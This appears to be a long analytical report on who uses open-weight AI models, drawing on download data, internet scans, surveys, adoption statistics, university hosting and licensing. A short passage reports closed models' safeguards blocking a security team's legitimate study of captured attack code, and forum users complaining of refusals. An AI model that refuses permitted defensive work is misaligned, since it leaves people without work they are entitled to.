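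Longpre and colleagues tried to remove the automatic requests by counting at most one download per user per day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of downloads. Their total for the five years to August 2025 was 2.2 billion, less than Friedman's raw count for one month. Downloads have grown quickly, but much of the difference probably comes from machines repeatedly requesting the same files. For some results, Longpre and colleagues also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps requesting old models.

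Download counts can also greatly understate use. Lambert and Brand point out that a company may download a model once and then run it from its own copy for years. Cloud companies store copies too, and some users download from sites other than Hugging Face, such as China's ModelScope. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, fetches them from its own library by default. A model's download count on Hugging Face could therefore be hundreds of times higher or lower than its number of users.

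### Small models and invisible software

Hugging Face published another report in August 2026, which The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises. The site then held 2.96 million models, and 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. About 44,000 models, or 1.5%, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Models with under 1 billion parameters received 83% of downloads, and those with over 100 billion received 1%. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), adds that the last two figures cover only models of known size.

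A model with under 1 billion parameters would run on almost any phone, but most of the models behind the 83% can't hold a conversation, so the figure isn't evidence that huge numbers of people have a chatbot on their own device. The popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, is an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can find other sentences with a similar meaning. A shop might use one to run its website's search box without its customers knowing.

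Friedman sorted the downloads by what the models do. Text generation, the category that includes chatbots, made up 17.6%. Models that compare, search or rank text made up about 28%, image-to-text models 10% and speech recognition nearly 7%. Of the ten most downloaded models, only Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, generates text. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026.

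Lambert and Brand give a better picture of the models people might talk to, because they limited their tracking to about 1,500 prominent text-generating models released since ChatGPT. By March 2026, models with under 10 billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary laptop, had received about three-quarters of the downloads. Those with 7 to 9 billion received a third of all downloads, more than any other size group.

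This only weakly supports Mozilla.ai's view that small models are widely used outside the gateways. Automated tests download small models because they are quick to fetch, and developers release many more small models than large ones. After Hugging Face adjusted for the number of releases, a typical popular model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as one with over 100 billion.

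### The people who repackage models

Home users mostly rely on converted copies of models, and volunteers make most of these. In August 2026 Hugging Face hosted 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, and the Qwen team had published only 54 of them.

Downloads of converted models are the best sign in the Hugging Face data that people run models locally. Longpre and colleagues looked at downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The lmstudio-community account had the most, with 16.4% of the total. It publishes models for LM Studio, a free program that lets people download a model and chat with it in an ordinary window. An account that packages models for ComfyUI, a program for making images, received another 5.4%, and one that converts models for Apple computers received 2.6%. Together, these three accounts received about a quarter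 of the downloads.

Many people were therefore running recent models on their own machines by 2025, but the percentages can't be converted into a number of people, because a hobbyist who tries a new model every evening is counted many more times than someone who downloads one model and uses it all year. Some people also run ComfyUI on rented servers.

Growth in uploads is even harder to interpret. The number of repositories (a model's page and files on Hugging Face) in GGUF format grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 16% for the main format that researchers use. This growth reflects a lot of effort to make models run locally, but a few busy accounts could be responsible for much of it. AI agents also created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn figures.

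Hugging Face reports that models published by independent developers, those with no company or institution behind them, rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025. This share is based on who published the models, not who downloaded them, so it doesn't show that AI is spreading to individuals. If a bank's engineers download a volunteer's conversion of a Qwen model, the download counts towards the independent share.

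The rise means that people outside the big companies now decide much of what others can easily run, but it is less clear whether many people do. In Longpre and colleagues' figures for the whole period, one individual's account, Bingsu, received 5.3% of downloads, more than Meta's research account. About half of Bingsu's downloads were of a tool for touching up AI-generated pictures.

### Counting computers that run Ollama

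The security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys scanned the public internet for 293 days in 2025, looking for computers that ran Ollama and that anyone could reach. They found 175,108 in 130 countries, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*.

Most of the computers appeared only briefly, and the scans found 36% of them exactly once. Another 13%, or about 23,000, turned up more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all sightings. The count of these frequently seen computers is probably the most reliable figure in the study. Internet providers often change a home customer's address, so if the scans identified computers by address, one home computer could be counted as several.

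SentinelLABS classified the networks in two ways. By type of network operator, 56% of the computers were on networks that provide fixed internet lines, including home broadband. Under broader categories, 32% were on telecom or home networks, 32% were with the largest cloud companies, and most of the rest were on smaller hosting services or networks SentinelLABS couldn't classify. Offices also use fixed lines, so the share of computers in people's homes could be well under half.

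The computers on telecom and home networks held more models on average but were less often running one when scanned. This would fit hobbyists, who collect models and try them out in the evening. Computers at small hosting companies stayed online longer and were more often running a model, much like an ordinary web service.

The computers' locations also suggest that a technical elite runs them. Virginia, which has less than 3% of the American population but many data centres, had 18% of the American computers. Beijing had 30% of those in China, and Shanghai and Guangdong together had another 21%. SentinelLABS concludes that the machines cluster around infrastructure hubs.

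The models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the computers, and models with 1 to 3 billion or 4 to 7 billion were nearly as common. About 72% of the model versions used 4-bit formats. In the most popular format, Q4_K_M, Llama-3.1-8B takes just under 5 GB and a 14-billion-parameter model about 8.5 GB. Even people with access to a cloud server mostly ran models that would fit on a good home computer, far below the best open-weight models of the time. The most common setup was two or three models, on 41% of the computers, and only 1.5% had 20 or more.

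The census leaves out nearly everyone who uses Ollama with its default settings, because the program then accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and outside scans can't find it. People who open it to the internet usually want to share it or use it from somewhere else, which makes them more technical than the average user, or more careless. The scans also leave out people who use LM Studio or llama.cpp. The 175,108 computers could be most of the world's Ollama installations or one in a hundred, and the scans provide no way to tell which.

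### What forum members wanted

Data from downloads and scans don't show why people run models on their own machines. The best source on their reasons is a study of the r/LocalLLaMA forum by Lee and colleagues, who collected posts from March 2023 to January 2025. In that time, 61,408 people commented on the forum. The researchers used software to group the posts by topic, then read the most active discussions on the topics relevant to their study. About 5,600 people took part in those discussions, and at least three-quarters of them wrote no more than two comments each.

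Members commonly ran models locally for privacy and reliability. They also wanted to avoid refusals and lectures from closed models, which they called censorship, and many enjoyed experimenting.

Some professionals share hobbyists' complaint about refusals. In 2026, Hugging Face's security team wanted to study attack code it had captured during an intrusion. The AI Wire reports that the safeguards of the leading closed models blocked the work, so the team used a quantized copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers.

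Members complained that open models had a steep learning curve and were worse than closed ones, particularly in languages other than English. They also found closed services more efficient to run. Much of this is now out of date, because the posts end before the rise of agents and the release of models that run on a gaming card and are only months behind the frontier on coding.

The study also wasn't designed to measure how common each motive was. Lee and colleagues chose the discussions with the most comments, which tend to be arguments about principles. They excluded threads about specific consumer hardware and operating system troubleshooting, where beginners would be most likely to ask for help. People who tried to install a model, failed and gave up probably never posted, so the barriers may be more serious than they appear on the forum.

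### What developers say in surveys

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of 1,411 developers by the research firm SlashData. It found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

These shares add up to 100%, so the survey seems to cover only developers who already use some kind of AI model. It also groups developers who rent Kimi K3 from a host with those who run Qwen at home, so it doesn't measure how many run models locally. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but it also reported that developers who used open models got them into a finished product 12 percentage points less often than those who used closed models.

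The survey does show why using open models is hard, and how much that depends on where a developer works:

| Problem with open models | All | North America | Western Europe and Israel | South Asia | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% | 26% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% | 27% | 20% | 39% | 28% |
| Complexity of deployment and hosting | 23% | 24% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
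| Lack of specialised support | 22% | 16% | 17% | 31% | 23% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% | 15% | 18% | 22% | 17% |
| No major problems | 12% | 21% | 9% | 5% | 4% |

Developers in North America were four or five times as likely as those in South Asia or South America to report no major problems. The samples from those regions had between 147 and 277 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Costs troubled developers about equally everywhere, which is surprising because a $7,000 machine is much more expensive relative to an Indian salary than to an American one. One likely reason is that the sample left out developers who couldn't afford to use open models at all.

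Only 17% complained about model quality. People who had given up on open models mostly cited practical difficulties with running them, while cost and compliance did little to distinguish those who left from those who stayed. The steep learning curve that forum members complained about therefore still seems to be a problem for professionals in 2026, even though the models have improved greatly.

### Are they all hobbyists and professionals?

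Good evidence supports part of the usual picture of local users. The forum had both enthusiasts and people who used models for work, including members who sold installations to businesses. Enthusiasm for new models also shows on Hugging Face, where users can "like" a model. Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a good gaming card, received over 13,000 likes in its first month and nearly 19,000 within three, the fastest rise the site had recorded until then. Most likes come from people who follow new releases, while software accounts for most downloads, so all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had only 5,156 likes after 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

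Researchers also use open-weight models. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网. Many of those researchers use university servers rather than their own machines. Large companies show interest too. Over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face, though a company can have an account without running any models.

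The claim that hardly anyone outside technical communities runs models locally is weakly supported. It rests mainly on reasoning about how difficult and expensive local running is, because almost all the evidence comes from places where technical people gather. A survey of developers would miss a nurse who uses LM Studio, and so would a study of an enthusiast forum unless the nurse posted there. Download data would include the nurse's request, but downloads and scans don't record anyone's income, occupation or gender, and Reddit doesn't require its members to give them.

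LM Studio makes installation much easier than it was for early users, but a user still has to know that local models exist, choose one that fits in memory and accept weaker answers than a free chatbot gives. Most people have no strong reason to do that. Hugging Face has 13 million users, little more than 1% of the almost one billion people using general-purpose AI by early 2026, and many of those 13 million never run a model on their own machine. People can download models without an account, so the number of local users could be higher, but a large uncounted group of non-technical users seems unlikely.

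But non-technical people may run models without knowing it. Two of the ten most downloaded recent models in Longpre and colleagues' data were small versions of Llama and Qwen in a format for running inside a web browser. When someone visits a website that uses one, their browser may download the model and run it on their laptop without installing anything. Phone apps can include small models too. Running a model this way takes no skill and keeps the text on the device, so it could reach far more people than LM Studio. But the developer of the website or app chooses the model and can replace it in the next update, so users have much less control than a hobbyist who has the model file on disk.

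A survey of the general public could settle how many people deliberately run models on their own machines, and who they are. It would have to ask whether people had ever installed an AI model on their own computer, what they used it for, whether they still used it, and what their income and occupation were. Until then, it is reasonable to assume that deliberate users are mainly hobbyists and professionals, but this remains an assumption because hardly anyone has studied users other than hobbyists, developers and researchers, who are well documented.

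## How AI reaches poorer countries, small languages and public institutions

Someone who starts using AI in Lagos or Vientiane today will most likely open a free chatbot on a phone. This requires neither a bank card nor a phone with enough memory to run the model. Any claim that open weights spread AI to ordinary people has to be judged against this alternative.

### Free chatbots

In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The research firm Sacra quotes OpenAI's consumer product lead giving the same number for ChatGPT in early November. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. The two figures overlap because many people use both, but each is roughly 80 to 90 times Hugging Face's 13 million users.

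About 17 in 18 ChatGPT users pay nothing. CTV News reports that the service reached 900 million weekly users in late February, and OpenAI counted a little over 50 million subscribers when it had about that many users. An advertising trial reached $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks, which is only about 12 cents a year for each free user. Subscribers, business customers and investors cover most of the remaining cost, and free access lasts only as long as OpenAI thinks it is worth paying for.

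### Use by country

Microsoft regularly publishes estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. It takes anonymised data collected by its own software and adjusts for the devices people use, internet access and population. The September 21, 2026 edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

The first three rows of the table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last comes from a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. The Global North means the rich industrial countries, and the Global South means the rest.

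| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Over the whole period, AI use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the ratio between them barely changed. Because they started from different levels, the gap in percentage points grew by more than a quarter, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide.

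Most AI users already live in the Global South because far more people live there. To match the world average for AI use, the South must have about 79% of working-age people, which means the definition of the South must include China. That share gives the South about two-thirds of all users.

Africa is well behind the average for the Global South. South Africa had the continent's highest rate in the first quarter, at 23.1%, according to iAfrica. Namibia and Botswana were at about 15%, Egypt at 14.8% and Nigeria at 10.1%.

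Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the method. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) contrasts a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month with another report that put Kenyan use at 8.7%. The lower figure is close to Microsoft's estimate of 8.1% for late 2025, reported in Citizen Digital's *Kenya leads AI use in East Africa, but still below global average*.

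The survey counts only people who are online, which raises its figure but can't explain the whole difference from Microsoft's. For both figures to be right, fewer than one in ten Kenyans would have to be online. The survey probably reached unusually keen internet users, while Microsoft has to estimate the habits of people who own a phone but no computer.

Microsoft's world figure looks low too. Its 18.8% of the roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64 is about 1 billion, fewer than the weekly users OpenAI alone reported three months later. OpenAI's count may include duplicate accounts and people outside that age range, but it leaves out the many people in China who use other chatbots. Microsoft's data are probably better for following trends than for counting people, and the undercount may be largest where most people go online by phone.

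### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek looks like the best evidence that open weights bring AI to poorer countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's share of the AI market at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. These are shares of each country's AI users, so Cuba's 49% may still be a small number of people. The report also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, and EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* singles out Ethiopia and Uganda. Few people in North America or Europe used it.

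Microsoft gives several reasons for the pattern. American services face restrictions in some of these countries. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card. Chinese companies, including Huawei, promoted it in African markets and built it into telecom services. Microsoft also credits DeepSeek's release of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

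The licence matters to developers, but not to someone in Havana who opens the app. The app would be just as free if DeepSeek had kept the weights to itself, as OpenAI and Google do with the models behind their free chatbots. If Microsoft measured DeepSeek's share the same way it measured AI use in general, the figures mostly cover the app and website, and would leave out a Kenyan company running DeepSeek's weights on its own server. The figures are good evidence that a free chatbot can spread in places American companies don't serve, but very little evidence about the effect of open weights.

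The open weights could still have helped indirectly. They made DeepSeek famous among developers, and a telecom company can build the model into its own service without depending on DeepSeek's servers. Microsoft's data can't separate these effects from the effect of the price.

People who use DeepSeek's app have no more control than people who use ChatGPT. They depend on one company in China, and their own government can block the app. Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit its use over alleged security risks, according to AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, and Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, has banned its staff from using it. Downloaded weights are harder to block, and a company that would hesitate to type client documents into a Chinese app can run a Chinese model on its own machines. But running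 a model locally requires suitable hardware, which most people in Cuba or Ethiopia don't have.

### Electricity, connections and memory

Nearly four billion people lack the basics they would need to use AI at all, according to Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025). The first-quarter report breaks this down:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
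| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

If the South had the North's internet access, and its new internet users took up AI at the same rate as people already online there, about 21% of people in the South would use AI. That would close a little under half of the gap with the North. This estimate is generous, since the people who come online last probably have less money and schooling. The rest of the gap must come from factors such as skills, language and how useful AI is in people's work.

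A local model works without a constant connection, but someone still has to download it, and a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 2 GB. The text of a 21,000-token conversation, the average for a person on OpenRouter, takes about 80 kilobytes. Even if a chatbot app transfers ten times as much data as the text, the download uses as much data as over 2,000 such conversations. A local model therefore doesn't suit people with a slow or expensive connection who only chat now and then, but it does suit people with no connection, who can copy the file from someone else's memory card.

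Electricity is a fairly small obstacle to running models on a laptop. A laptop that draws 30 watts and generates 25 tokens per second uses about a tenth of a watt-hour on a 300-token answer. A full 50 watt-hour battery would cover about 500 such answers if the laptop did nothing else.

The bigger problem is the device, since many people cannot afford even a basic laptop, let alone a desktop that can hold a large model. On a phone with 4 GB of memory, the operating system and other apps use part of it, so the phone could hold a model of at most one or two billion parameters. With an internet connection, the same phone can use a free and far stronger chatbot that runs in a data centre. For most people in poorer countries who are online, a local model is therefore less capable and no cheaper. Its advantages are privacy, control and working offline.

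allAfrica's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026) describes a farmer in Kenya who gets weather and planting advice on a basic phone and a teacher in Nigeria who uses a chatbot to help students catch up in maths. A basic phone can't hold a language model, so any AI behind the farmer's advice must run on a server. These are illustrations, not trials, so we can't tell from them whether harvests or marks improved. According to B&FT's *What the World Bank AI report means for Africa* (2026), the World Bank published its first detailed assessment of AI use in poor countries, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, only in 2026.

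To show that open weights help here, a trial would have to compare an offline model with both a free online chatbot and no AI. A gain over no AI would show only that AI is useful. If the chatbot did equally well wherever there was a signal, the argument for the offline model would be that it works where there is none.

### Languages

More people seem to use AI when models get better at their language. According to Microsoft, GPT-3.5 scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026, and the country is ChatGPT's second-largest market for subscriptions, after the United States. But it is unclear how much of the growth came from better Korean, because the government was also promoting AI and millions of Koreans first tried ChatGPT to make cartoon-style pictures that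 had gone viral.

AI models have also improved in Japanese. Microsoft reports that on a general knowledge test, GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, while GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. All of these gains came from closed models, and users got them through free chatbots.

Korean and Japanese are spoken in rich countries and have a great deal of text online. Microsoft's broader evidence comes from a test in 14 languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Each of the 14 has at least tens of millions of speakers. A company has little commercial reason to improve its model in a language with 50,000 speakers.

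Open weights have an advantage here because a university or volunteer group can train a model further on its own texts without asking the developer. Hugging Face finds that models and datasets are mostly used in the regions where they were developed, and that developers often pick the models that best represent their languages. A European project, for instance, trained the open model Teuken-7B from scratch on all 24 official EU languages.

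The advantage is smaller for people with cheap devices, which need heavily compressed models, because Marie and Fujita measured losses in such models. Someone who trains a model on a small language may do better to host it on a server than to expect speakers to run it on their phones.

### Where the data centres are

The United States and China host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. The figure covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

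The location of data centres hardly seems to affect how many people use AI. In early 2026, 31.3% of working-age people in the United States used it, which ranked the country 21st, compared with 48.6% in Norway and 43.0% in New Zealand. Text travels across the world in a fraction of a second, so a chatbot works almost as well from a data centre on another continent.

The server's location matters much more for control. A hospital that has to keep patient records in the country can't send them to a server abroad, even one running an open-weight model. Without a local data centre to rent from, the hospital can download the model but has to buy its own machine to run it, or do without. A government that worries about foreign sanctions has the same problem, because a foreign host can cut off its access.

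Several governments have started to invest in AI models and data centres. According to Hugging Face, South Korea chose five national champions in 2025 to build competitive models, and has since agreed a data-centre partnership with the American startup Reflection AI. Hugging Face says such investments are already benefiting countries with thriving AI training industries. South Korea, Switzerland and Britain can afford these investments, but Ethiopia would find it much harder to pay for them, even though it can download the same model weights.

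### Public hosting

A public institution can run open-weight models on its own servers and let its staff, students or citizens use them through a web page or an API. Users need no special hardware or skills, and an institution they already deal with handles their text.

Ahmed, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting*, report what Dutch universities have learned from doing this. They drew on a workshop in Delft in March 2026 with more than 80 participants, including engineers, teachers, researchers and policy staff. They present the results as observations from practice and not as statistics. The main services are:

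| Service | Operator | Hardware | Use and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula | Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam | Two graphics processors | At most about 35 users at once |
| TULIP | Delft University of Technology | Three Nvidia L40S graphics processors | Mainly API access for research and teaching |
| AI Hub | SURF, the Dutch universities' shared IT organisation | A shared cluster | National pilot |
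| Blablador | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | Began on RTX 3090 gaming cards, now also uses supercomputers and the cloud | One person at first, later four, and still hiring |

The hardware needed is modest. If each person sends ten requests during an eight-hour day and each request takes 30 seconds, each person is active about 1% of the time. A service that can handle 35 users at once could then in principle serve over 3,000 people. The actual number would be lower because people tend to work at the same hours. Delft ran a ten-week course with 300 students and weekly assignments. If a third of them worked on the evening before a deadline, they alone would need nearly three times Nebula's peak.

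Small servers also limit which models a service can run. An L40S has 48 GB of memory, so TULIP's three have 144 GB, not much more than a single DGX Spark, though the memory is faster. Kimi K3's file is more than ten times the size of that memory. Some workshop participants said being "six months behind" the best closed models would be acceptable for many academic uses. A service of this size is probably further behind, since the models that fit a gaming card trail by about ten months and the best open-weight models need far bigger machines. Nebula gets around this limit by also connecting its users to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek through the same account, though their text then leaves the university.

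Ahmed and colleagues give no costs in euros, but staff are likely to be the largest expense. If one engineer costs $100,000 a year, that money would buy 250 billion tokens from a host that charges $0.40 per million. At a university of 30,000 people, that is over 8 million tokens each, or about 400 conversations of OpenRouter's average length. Dutch electricity is also expensive, and one concern after the workshop was that buying tokens might be cheaper than local hosting for light or irregular use. Low use also makes buying hardware a bad deal for people running models at home.

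Universities have other reasons to run models themselves. Every new commercial provider gives privacy officers another contract to review, and researchers often have data they can't send outside the university. A company can also withdraw a model in the middle of a research project, after which nobody can repeat the experiment unless the university has the weights and can keep the old version. Equal access is another reason, because students who can pay for the best chatbots may have an advantage over those who can't.

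Students and staff use commercial services anyway. One institution at the workshop counted about 3.5 million API calls a month from its network to commercial AI providers, most of them outside any official arrangement. This averages only about 1.4 calls per second. Agents and automated tests make hosting difficult, rather than the number of users, because they send requests in bursts that often far exceed ordinary use. Blablador had to limit how many requests each user could send once agents became common, and SURF had a similar experience.

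Running the service takes continuing work. Ahmed and colleagues list monitoring, user support, security and decisions about which models to keep. Cooling limits which chips a university's data centre can take. Some professional cards failed often, while gaming cards were surprisingly stable at Blablador. It is unclear who would be responsible if someone used a university's open model to cause harm. Users also have to trust the institution, since its administrators could in principle read what they type, though Nebula records only how much people use it, not their conversations.

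Some countries also build the models publicly. The Swiss AI Initiative developed Apertus as a fully open model with public weights and data, so any university can host it or check how it was trained. The Dutch project GPT-NL is publishing its code and documentation and aims to give Dutch academics access, but it doesn't plan to let everyone download the weights. A university in Ghana or Laos can therefore use Apertus today, but can at most treat GPT-NL as an example to follow.

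Such a university might find it easier to get two graphics processors like Nebula's than to hire four staff like Blablador's, because engineers with these skills can find better-paid work abroad. Sharing one service among many institutions, as SURF is trying to do, would spread the cost of staff and let the country put the servers wherever the power supply is most reliable. But people would need an internet connection to use it, and about a third of people in the Global South don't have one.

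## Who controls the supply of open-weight models

A university that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers controls that copy. The developer, and sometimes the developer's government, decides whether to release a better model and on what terms.

### What a developer can take back

Developers can't delete copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can't either, so export controls can work only at other points in the supply chain.

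A developer of open-weight models can still keep its next model closed, abandon the current one, put a stricter licence on the next release or charge more for its own hosted version. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla, but its customers could switch to another host running the same weights.

An open-weight model that is never updated quickly falls behind the frontier. If every developer stopped publishing weights now, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from about three months to 15 months after a year. At METR's doubling time, frontier models could then handle tasks about 18 times as long as K3.1 Pro can, compared with 1.8 times today. K3.1 Pro would still do everything it does now, which may be enough for many users. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) observes that companies often set up an open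 model once and never replace it.

Developers also decide what goes into the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro. The model still matched a strong closed model in AISI's network attack tests, so the cut had a limited effect at most. Political content raises a similar issue. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a NewsGuard study in which many Chinese models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese false claims 60% of the time. Users can train a model further to change such behaviour, but few would notice the problem or have the skill to fix it.

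### Who trains the leading models

In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists the key open-weight releases of each year. All four from 2023 came from Meta or France's Mistral. Chinese companies made two of the four from 2024, five of the six from 2025, and all four from February to August 2026. By Mozilla's count, Chinese companies also built seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August.

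Amazon, whose earlier Nova models were closed, joined them on December 1 with Ergo. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its rivals, including these from DeepSWE, a coding test, and AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work:

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 77.9 | 73.3 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 74.2 | 70.0 |
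| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 69.5 | 62.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, United States | 56.6 | 49.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, United States | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Amazon ran the DeepSWE tests itself and took the other scores from an independent leaderboard. Its comparison left out DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most widely used developers. Ergo beat K3.1 Pro by 65.4 to 58.6 on Amazon's private coding test, but that test draws on work from Amazon's own businesses.

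Users have several suppliers, though perhaps fewer than the number of releases suggests. Lambert thinks only the most successful open models get any real use, and expects many smaller developers to narrow their focus to niches or change their business.

### Why companies give weights away

Amazon says it released Ergo, its first open-weight model, because customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. It also has a commercial reason, since it rents out computers. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of which are active for each token, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*. At 4 bits per parameter it would take up about 550 GB and need five desktops with 128 GB of memory each, so most customers will rent computers to run it.

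Many users of Ergo, Amazon's first open-weight model, will probably rent it from Amazon. The company optimised Ergo for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as finding it unclear how easily others could run it at first. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a "Turbo" version on Amazon's newest chips generates 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 for the standard hosted version. Only Amazon offers this fastest version, although anyone can get the weights. Nvidia has a similar motive to release free models, because people who run them often need its chips.

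Companies without a cloud or chip business need another reason to release open-weight models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, built an economic model of this choice using data from Hugging Face. In their model, each developer decides how open to make a release, and other companies decide which release to build on. Openness reduces the developer's sales, but it attracts companies whose work with the release helps the developer improve the next one.

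Jamison and Yu's preliminary estimates put the immediate benefits of openness at less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that long-run gains make up the rest, but they infer those gains by assuming that companies choose the most profitable level of openness. The data could look the same if companies were seeking prestige, responding to government encouragement or misjudging what would pay.

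If Jamison and Yu are right, developers will publish weights only as long as they expect to learn enough from doing so. Jamison and Yu cite work by Habibi suggesting that this incentive may weaken as a developer's models approach the frontier.

### Moves from open to closed

Alibaba fits that prediction. It offered Qwen 3.6-Plus only through an API, according to *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a Chinese blog post by Old Zhang's AI Learning. It has kept publishing smaller models, such as Qwen3.8 27B and Qwen4 35B-A3B. Home users lost little, since they couldn't have run a very large model, but hosting providers and companies with their own servers lost the option of running it themselves.

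MiniMax published M2.7's weights but forbade commercial use without written permission. Moonshot delayed publishing K3.1 Pro's weights by about twelve days, during which it had no competition from other hosts.

Some developers have moved the other way. Amazon changed course, and Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer. Moonshot has kept publishing its strongest models, although they are closer to the frontier than anyone else's. So far, the evidence suggests that developers are attaching more conditions to open weights rather than giving up on them.

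### What the licences allow

A licence sets out what people may legally do with the file. IntuitionLabs (2026) counted eight major developers of open-weight language models in September and found no two with identical licensing. Three leading families differ most in what they let companies sell:

| Release | Commercial use |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models | Anyone may use, change and sell them |
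| Kimi K3 | Free inside a company, but selling it as a service takes a separate agreement with Moonshot |
| Amazon Ergo | Anyone may run, adapt and modify it under Amazon's own licence |

News coverage gives few details of Amazon's conditions, though The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) warns businesses of "license tradeoffs". Nvidia's licence is closer to DeepSeek's. NVIDIA (2026) allows commercial use and modified versions in its Open Model Agreement, and claims no ownership of the models' output.

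Moonshot's licence terms have become much stricter. The only special condition in Kimi K2's 2025 licence was that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3's licence includes a clause requiring an agreement "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose". The blog Interconnected (not Interconnects) interprets this to mean that internal use stays free but companies hosting the model must make a deal with Moonshot. It expects Moonshot to get a share of their revenue. In its view, Moonshot needs the money because K3 was expensive to train and the company hopes to list on the stock market.

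The K3 licence may already affect prices. When Willison wrote in July, seven hosts offered K3 on OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Competition among hosts can't bring the price down to the cost of running the model if every host needs the developer's permission and pays it a share. Another possible explanation for the matching prices is that the model was new and chips were scarce.

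People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company must also follow the host's terms, so they can have fewer rights than people who download it. Databricks, which sells data and AI services, forbids customers from using its hosted Kimi models to build anything that competes with them.

### llama.cpp and Hugging Face

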